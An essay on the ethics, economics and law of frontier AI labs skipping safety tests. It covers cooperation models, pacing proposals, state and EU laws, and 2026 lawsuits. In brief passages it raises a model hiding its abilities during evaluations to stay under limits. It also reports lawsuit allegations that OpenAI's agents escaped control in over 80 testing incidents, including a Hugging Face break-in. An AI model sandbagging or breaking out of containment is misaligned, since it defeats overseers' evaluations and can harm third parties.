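Outside testers make it harder for a lab to be too lenient with itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and used evidence that is not public. Such a review can give rivals a reason to believe that the testing took place, though it does not make testing faster.

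Shared test suites save time because labs don't each have to design and debug their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described some common methods. In one, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model, and testers measure how much the model improves the novices' success. But labs using the same suite will all miss the same dangers.

If a model could kill people, none of these measures replaces the relevant test, and a lab that lacks the resources to run it can hold the model back or release a weaker one. For less serious faults, a small lab that tested for the worst dangers, staged its release and disclosed the remaining risks would have a good case that it had done enough. A giant lab would not have that case, because it has the resources for the full eight weeks of testing.

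### The duty to seek common rules

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that people in a lawless condition have a duty to leave it. He reasons that without a public authority, each person does what seems right to him, so nobody is secure against the others, however good they all are. People who cannot avoid one another must therefore submit to common laws, and they do wrong in the highest degree if they choose to remain without them.

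Kant's argument applies to AI developers only by analogy, because they already live under the law of property and contract. But where testing is voluntary, each lab decides for itself how much is enough, and neither its rivals nor the public can rely on that decision. Kant had enforceable public law in mind, so a pledge that any company may withdraw would not fulfil the duty.

Some business ethicists also think that a firm caught up in a bad practice must work to end it. De George, like Heath, expects companies to work for better rules, and he holds that multinationals should help build just institutions in countries that lack them. The Sullivan Principles, a code for American companies in South Africa under apartheid, at first covered how the companies treated their own workers. From 1984 the code also required them to campaign against apartheid. Leon Sullivan, who wrote it, decided in 1987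 that the approach had failed and called on the companies to leave. A firm's efforts at reform may therefore justify staying in a bad system only for a time.

AI researchers accepted a version of this duty early. One of the 23 Asilomar principles from 2017 is that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who called cutting corners "really just an act of selfishness". A lab that cuts corners because it sincerely fears a more careless rival isn't simply being selfish, but it has even more reason to want common rules, because they would restrain the rival too.

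### Is support for rules cheap?

A company risks little by calling for regulation if it expects none to pass. It can also oppose every actual bill by arguing that a better one should come from somewhere else. The history of California's SB 1047 illustrates both problems. This 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. OpenAI, which had called for regulation of advanced AI, opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk backed the bill, but a year later his company xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report.

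OpenAI's more recent statements are similarly hard to judge. In September 2026 Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would say this sincerely, because a rule that binds it alone puts it behind, but a lab that wanted no rule at all could give the same reply.

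Anthropic has given stronger evidence of sincerity. It endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed an attempt that year to stop states from regulating AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the frontier. He adds, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company should remain liable for careless harm even if it has complied with the legislation, which would expose his own company to lawsuits.

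However, Anthropic will wait only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). A conditional cooperator might reasonably do this, since a longer wait is less of a competitive disadvantage when rivals must wait too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the plan a step in the right direction but inadequate, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

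The best way to judge a lab's support for testing rules is to see whether it backs a specific, enforceable proposal that would burden the lab itself. Even if it does, it isn't entitled to skip tests in the meantime, because campaigning for a future rule does not protect the people today's model endangers.

### What makes cooperation likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when developers will maintain an acceptable level of safety work in the expectation that others will too. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. If the lab cooperates, it gets a when the rival also does and b when the rival does not. If it defects, it gets c when the rival cooperates and d when neither does. Cooperating pays if

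pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Five changes make this more likely. The table applies them to the two-lab assurance game, with a = 3, b = 1, c = 2.5 and d = 2. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Factor | What changes for Lab A | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It grows more confident that Lab B will test | Outside testers confirm Lab B's evaluations |
| Shared upside | Mutual testing is worth more (a rises) | A shared test suite cuts the cost |
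| Low exposure | Testing alone costs less (b rises) | Some large buyers accept only tested models |
| Low advantage | Skipping alone gains less (c falls) | Customers leave a lab that skips |
| Shared downside | Mutual skipping is worth less (d falls) | A scandal damages the whole industry |

At the original payoffs, Lab A tests only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that Lab B will test. Improving any one of the four payoffs by half a unit lowers that threshold to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone achieves nothing, a penalty of more than 1 unit for every lab that skips testing would be enough to make testing the better choice. Askell and colleagues note that trust can backfire in games like chicken.

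Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they do. Industries can sometimes supply part of this pressure themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes and report that experts generally rate the nuclear industry's inspection body above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

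For AI, they recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, collaborating on research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. They admit that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing, but real companies can test a little or a lot and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. The model also assumes at least a moderate advantage from moving first, which may not exist.

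### Measuring, verifying and staying within competition law

Developers have begun to discuss what a common limit would measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone.

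In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's measure of overall ability (137 compared with 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

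Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Labs that adopted such limits would have to run evaluations to know whether they could proceed, so skipping tests might delay a lab instead of putting it ahead. The limits would also give labs a reason to want low scores, and a model that hid its abilities during testing would help its developer stay under them.

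Rivals will rely on a limit only if they can check that others are keeping to it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish audited figures on how they use their computing power. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Checking that a safety test took place should be easier, since an evaluator can confirm it without revealing the model's design. It is harder to confirm that the test was good enough and that the lab released the version it had tested.

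Competition law is another obstacle, because it exists partly to stop rivals from colluding against their customers. Askell and colleagues reply that labs can stop competing on safety while still competing on everything else. But courts may not accept safety as an excuse for every agreement. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, ruling that a defence cannot rest on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable.

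Agreeing to use the same tests and publish the results is probably safer than agreeing to delay every release by eight weeks, which looks more like restricting supply. Labs could reduce the danger by letting an independent body set the standard and by keeping prices and product plans out of the discussions. They could avoid most of it by asking a legislature to require the testing.

### What the law demands

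Whether skipping a safety test is illegal depends on where the developer sells its models, how large they are and what it has promised.

| Law | Main duties that bear on testing | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Duties since August 2025, with powers to fine from August 2026 |
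| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments when releasing a new frontier model | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents | From 1 January 2027 |

Only the European law directly requires evaluations. A developer can comply by a method other than the voluntary code, but it breaks the law if it skips evaluations for a covered model. The law presumes that a model is in the most capable class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

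California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. A lab that skips a test its framework promises breaks the law, but one that never promised the test may only have to disclose its methods. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Those models may fall outside SB 53's reporting duty, although Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish risk reports.

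New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments instead align the act with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The two laws still differ on points such as incident reporting, which New York requires within 72 hours and California within 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which predates the amendments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

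In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and Congress had still not regulated AI by November 2026.

A legal duty to test changes the moral question. It gives Lab A more reason to expect that Lab B will test, and it settles whether five weeks are enough. It also removes the first of Kavka's conditions for copying a rival's violation, and it makes Hughes's argument for obeying safety laws under competitive pressure apply. A duty to disclose has a smaller effect, but it makes skipping tests on mere suspicion harder to justify, because a lab could read what its rivals have published.

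### Negligence and the November lawsuits

A lab can be liable for skipping a safety test even if no statute requires the test and no other lab runs it. American negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care, and the usual practice of its industry is evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle it. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, writing that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

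Kierans and colleagues attribute the ruling to the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo. By the same comparison, if an eight-week delay would cost Lab A $60 million and testing cuts the chance of harm by three percentage points, testing is worth its cost when the harm would exceed $2 billion ($60 million ÷ 0.03). Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, can influence what courts consider reasonable. A court might therefore judge a company by a standard the company had ignored because it was optional.

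Negligence law is nevertheless a weak incentive to test. Victims can sue only after they are harmed, and they must show that the missing test would probably have prevented the harm. That is difficult when nobody knows what the test would have found. If a criminal misused the model, victims must also persuade a court to hold the developer responsible. Kierans and colleagues think the developer should be responsible, as nuclear operators are when poor security lets an outsider cause an accident.

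Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 rely on California's unfair competition and public nuisance law, which lets plaintiffs ask a court to stop dangerous conduct before it does more harm. On 12 November, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, seeking an order to stop further development of the most advanced models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about human extinction. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

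Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes, fine the company $2,500 for each violation and make it give up any resulting profits.

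OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If Pusateri means that other labs have the same problem, *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this would not excuse OpenAI. He may have a fairer complaint if the state enforces the law only against OpenAI.

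Neither suit is mainly about skipped pre-release tests. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke out, so if Bonta's case succeeds, it would show that a developer can also be at fault for testing carelessly. An order in that case would bind only OpenAI and could put it behind its rivals, whereas the order the nonprofits seek would bind five leading American developers, though not their competitors in China.
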